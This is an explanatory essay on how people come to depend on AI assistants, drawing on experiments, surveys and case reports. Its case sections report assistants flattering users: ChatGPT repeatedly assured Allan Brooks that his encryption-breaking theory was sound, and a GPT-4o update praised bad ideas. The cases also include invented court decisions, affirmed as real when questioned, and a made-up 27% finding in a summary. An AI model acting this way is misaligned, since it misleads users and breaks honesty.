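Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Developers in the AI group would therefore have trouble checking code the assistant later wrote for them.

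In the earlier example with $500 mistakes, a $10 check that caught 80% of them cut the average cost per question from $25 to $15. Suppose the user's skill fades until the same check catches only 40%. Checking every answer then costs an average of $25 per question ($10 for the check and $15 for missed mistakes), the same as never checking. If the skill fades any further, the user saves money by giving up checking. They then get even less practice, so each decision can be sensible even as the user gets steadily worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

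The nurse in the track-record example did better than the assistant by overruling it in a few well-chosen disagreements. A nurse who can no longer tell when to overrule it would do better to always follow it. Heavy deference can therefore weaken a user's judgment until deferring becomes the rational choice, and the user's results may look no worse until the assistant changes or is unavailable.

### Uses that help people learn

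Some of the experiments found gains. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use AI, and all then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

Most students who used the AI asked it to explain things. When they no longer had access to it, these students kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay for them lost their improvement in essay quality. The students chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers. Gains also tended to be larger among students with better grades, and some students broke the rules on the first test, though this explains at most a modest part of the difference.

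*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign of harm. People who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse on unaided questions about it, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so they don't show whether participants could have diagnosed a new problem.

An assistant can also judge a person's work instead of doing it. In a trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But more effort isn't always better. In another trial, of 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those whom the AI told what to fix. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI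 Tutoring Productive* that AI tutoring in mathematics worked best within a structure that made students learn from their mistakes, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

The resulting advice is to attempt the question first and then ask the assistant what is wrong with the attempt. Fan cautions that experiments have randomized the kind of help people get, but not how much of the thinking they do themselves. The advice is plausible and easy to follow for someone who wants to learn the subject, but a patient with a headache has no reason to follow it.

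### Similar answers and similar writing

Assistants tend to give similar answers even when many different answers would be acceptable. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The responses formed two main clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The experiment on highlighting passages in documents found a similar pattern.

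In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, especially those by less creative writers, but as a group the stories with AI ideas were less varied.

The essays in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes were no more alike when students had AI. This may be because most students used the AI for explanations and wrote the text themselves, or because students writing on the same topic had the same introductory reading, which would have made their essays fairly similar even without AI.

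An assistant can shift its users' opinions as well as their style. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with an assistant set to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side and to report agreeing with it afterwards. If everyone used an assistant with the same slight lean, their opinions might all move in the same direction.

If everyone comes to agree on which medicines are dangerous together, and they are right, the loss of variety does no harm. Variety is more valuable for questions with no single right answer, and for those whose right answer is still unknown, because somebody has to try unpopular answers.

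### The cost to the group

Agreement among people who all asked the same assistant is no stronger evidence than one answer from it, as with the guru's followers. If five friends repeat the assistant's "yes" from the earlier example, an undecided patient should become 82% confident in it. If the friends were each as reliable as the assistant but had reached the answer independently, the patient should be more than 99.9% confident. The friends may not mention where they got the answer, and the patient may not think to ask.

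Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sensible individual choices can produce a bad result for a group, a problem they call algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two employers choose from the same applicants, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than either employer, so that each prefers it, they can make worse hires overall than if both had used their own judgement.

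Something similar can happen with beliefs. Suppose nine pharmacists vote on whether pairs of medicines are safe together. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. An assistant is right 90% of the time, so any pharmacist who adopts its answers becomes more accurate.

| Pharmacists who vote as the assistant says | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 98.5% |
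| 2 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 93.2% |
| 5 or more | 90.0% |

The committee makes better decisions when one pharmacist defers to the assistant. Once five defer, the assistant decides every vote, and the committee is wrong five times as often as it was without the assistant. Real pharmacists make some of the same mistakes, so the loss in a real committee would be smaller. There would be no loss if the assistant were right more than 98% of the time.

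Shared deference changes how errors are distributed even if it doesn't make them more common. If 1,000 pharmacists each make separate mistakes on 5% of questions, about 50 of them will be wrong on a typical question, and their colleagues can correct them. If all 1,000 rely on an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, they will all be wrong on the same one question in twenty, and none of them will disagree. One advantage of a shared source is that the company behind it may be able to correct an error for everyone at once, but only after someone outside the group finds it.

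The committee can use the assistant without this loss. If all nine pharmacists write down their own answers first, and the assistant's answer then counts as two extra votes, the majority is right 98.9% of the time, which is higher than in any row of the table. This works only while the pharmacists can still answer the questions on their own.

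## Surveys and case reports of dependence on one assistant

Surveys and case reports cover ordinary life, unlike the experiments, but with much less control. Surveys show fairly well how many people ask assistants about news, health and elections, but they show poorly how many depend on a single assistant or check its answers. Case reports describe a few failures closely enough to show what went wrong.

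### Use for news, health and elections

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its latest Digital News Report. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, although Press Gazette notes that the figure is not rising in the UK or the US. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news, so most people who use chatbots for news also have other sources that could contradict the chatbot.

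Some people use chatbots in ways that weaken this protection. A third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. If they accept the chatbot's assessment, they can no longer use that source as an independent check on the chatbot. About a quarter (24%) said one reason they use chatbots for news is that they go to a chatbot first for most things.

In a Pew survey from June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

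In a YouGov survey, only 8% of Americans said they turn first to AI for health information, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% who start with a health professional. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, who may then correct a mistake. But the assistant may have less information about the patient than the doctor does, since 26% of chatbot health users in the Pew survey said they would not be comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

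Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. In October 2026, 8% of US adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, 21% told the AP-NORC polling centre that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The 21% includes people who only planned to use AI, some of whom probably never did.

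In the same AP-NORC poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. In the audit described earlier, 5.9% of answers about voting contained an error that could have made someone miss a deadline or a required step. If the 12% each asked one question and the same error rate applied, about seven in every thousand adults would have received such an answer.

### How many people use only one assistant

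Surveys usually ask which assistants people use, which gives only a rough idea of how many people use just one. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT was used by 31%, Gemini by 21% and Copilot by 11%, and the figures for all the leading services add up to about 83%. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% had used at least one service, so the average user had used about 1.7 of them.

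If nobody used more than two services that week, 33% of adults used two and 17% used one, so about a third of users had a single assistant. If those with several averaged three each, about two-thirds of users had only one. PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication, reports that heavy users try several platforms while lighter users tend to settle on fewer.

People who use two assistants don't necessarily compare them. Someone may use Copilot at work because their employer pays for it and ChatGPT at home, and never put the same question to both. Comparing answers with a friend may not help much either, because both may well have asked the same assistant. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, so nearly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT.

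### How many people say they check

People tend to express caution about AI in polls. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), only 9% of adults said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it. But people who use AI often are more confident that they can spot its mistakes. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 51% of everyone else. This confidence is poor evidence of ability, since people in the experiments were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

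An earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, found that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health, and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health, did not follow up with a health professional. Some had little choice, since about one in five users said a major reason for turning to AI was that they couldn't afford to see a professional. Others may have had complaints too minor to need a doctor. KFF's June report suggests that few users of social media and AI verify what they find, but the pollsters asked only social media users about this.

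Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants listed the online sources they had used for health information in the past year. They also said whether they had cross-checked the information, including any from chatbots, and whether they had followed the advice.

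| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 23% | 58% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19% | 48% |

Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 had followed a chatbot's advice and only 12 had cross-checked, so at least 18 followed the advice without reporting any check. People who described how they checked chatbots mentioned web searches, medical websites, publications and a podcast, but nobody mentioned a doctor or pharmacist.

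With a sample of 63 people, the 19% is a rough estimate, with a margin of error running from about 11% to 30%. Only 17 of them had asked a chatbot about medication. People who take paid online surveys are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than most, and the chatbots of May 2024 were much worse than today's. The low rate of checking may look worse than it was, because someone who has already decided to ignore an answer has no reason to check it.

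Self-reports are weak evidence of checking, even in a large sample. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible. In the 27 markets where it asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or more than four in ten of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. When Pew tracked people's browsing, they clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew measured visits rather than people and a search page isn't a chatbot, but the gap is large enough to give reason to doubt the self-reports.

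A yes-or-no question about the past year also counts one check the same as a hundred. The most important figure is how often people check answers that are wrong, but no survey can measure this because people don't know which answers those were. "Checking" can also mean asking the same assistant whether it is sure, so someone who does this every time could honestly say they always check.

### Asking the same assistant for reassurance

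In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario who believed he had discovered a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The theory could supposedly break the encryption that protects the internet. It grew out of a question about the number pi, over about 300 hours of conversation during three weeks in May. Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was sound. He also wrote to experts and government agencies, but hardly anyone replied. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

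Brooks did much of what a careful person should do. He repeatedly expressed doubts and looked for experts, but he had no independent check until the end. His 50 questions gave him even less evidence than asking in 50 new chats would have, because ChatGPT answered each one after reading a conversation full of its own praise for the theory.

When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. The fresh start therefore probably mattered at least as much as the switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. Anyone who wants a second opinion on a long conversation should describe the claim again in a new chat, in neutral words, and leave out the first assistant's opinion of it.

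The case shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often it does. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so a failure that affected one in a million of them would have produced 500 cases a week. News reports of such failures could therefore be common even if the risk to any one user were tiny. OpenAI's estimate, published in October 2025, that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania is closer to a rate. But it doesn't show how many of those people the assistant had made worse, since some would have been ill anyway.

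### A true answer to a different question

A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet because he had read that table salt was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal level below 10. He recovered after three weeks in hospital. Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025.

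The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what it told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have taken a true statement about chemistry as advice about food.

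A calibrated confidence figure might not have protected him, because the answer could have deserved high confidence as chemistry, and a link to a chemistry page might have supported it. He needed an adviser who would ask what the substitute was for. The doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to someone who wanted to replace table salt. He had studied nutrition at college and may have known enough to design the experiment but not enough to see the danger.

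### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injury on a flight, New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the two main legal databases. He did not find it there, but his firm filed the brief anyway. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. They might have avoided a penalty if they had admitted the problem when the airline's lawyers first reported that they couldn't find the cases.

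ChatGPT had given Schwartz a case name and citation for each decision, so it seemed to be transparent about its sources. He could easily have checked them by looking up each decision in a legal database, and his profession required him to do so. He testified that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not realised it could invent cases, an explanation few lawyers could credibly give today.

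Courts have continued to receive filings that rely on material invented by AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on such material. It listed more than 500 cases by late 2025, when he was adding several a day. Many involved people representing themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer or a legal database.

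The count can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error, since the other side has a strong motive to check every citation and the judge may check too. If a tenant quotes an invented law in a letter to a landlord, the landlord may give in, and the error probably won't appear in any database.

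### Changes to GPT-4o and Grok

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the assistant began to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of another reward that had limited flattery. The new version had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

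Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed abruptly twice in 2025. On 14 May it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Many people on X use Grok to check whether posts are true, so for some hours they were relying on an assistant whose instructions had changed without their knowledge.

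Users did nothing differently in any of these episodes, and they noticed only because the changes were so crude. If Grok had mentioned South Africa only when asked about it, a user with no other source could easily have mistaken the answer for an ordinary one.

Checking with a second assistant works better for this error than for most. Assistants from different companies share many mistakes, but this one came from an edit that one company made to its own assistant's instructions. Anyone who put the same question to another company's assistant that day would probably have seen the difference at once.

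### An invented finding that its reader happened to recognise

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written. Claude reported that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, according to his account in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026). The research paper did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. It describes poetry workshops with two community groups, people with mental health needs and people who were refugees or seeking asylum, and analyses what their poems showed about environmental change. Claude also got the year of publication wrong.

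The summary was well written, and Illingworth thinks an exact figure makes a sentence seem checked. Illingworth would not have noticed the error from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's. Anyone could have found it by searching the paper for "27", but only if they had a reason to check.

Illingworth now asks the assistant for the original source of every number and every claim worth repeating, along with the exact supporting sentence, and then opens the source, because an assistant can invent the quotation too. This takes about two minutes. In Illingworth's experience, newer models have almost stopped inventing references, and the usual problem is now that summaries overstate their sources, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. Searching the source for a number wouldn't catch this kind of error, because the number would be there. The post cites a 2025 comparison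 of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals. That comparison is much better evidence of how common the problem is than one author's bad experience.

### Cases in which the assistant did better

People have also done better with an assistant than with the experts they had consulted. In 2023 the American programme *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who had been in pain for three years and had seen 17 doctors. His mother typed his symptoms and the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attaches to the spinal cord and restricts its movement. She took the suggestion to a neurosurgeon, who looked at the scan, confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

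If Courtney had deferred to any of the earlier doctors, Alex would have gone without the operation he needed. But she didn't simply defer to ChatGPT either. She gave it far more detail than most patients would, treated its answer as a possibility, and found someone who could check it against the scan. A wrong suggestion would probably have meant one more appointment for her.

Successful cases of plain deference are hard to find, perhaps because people have little to report. A patient who asks whether two medicines can be taken together, is correctly told yes and takes them has no reason to write about it. Neither does someone whose assistant was right when their pharmacist was wrong, unless they later find out. Published cases therefore over-represent dramatic outcomes, both rescues and disasters, and counting them would not show which is more common.

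Controlled tests can give a fairer comparison. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would probably have scored higher if they had adopted its answers more often. However, the researchers had already written the relevant facts into each case, whereas Courtney had to gather them herself.
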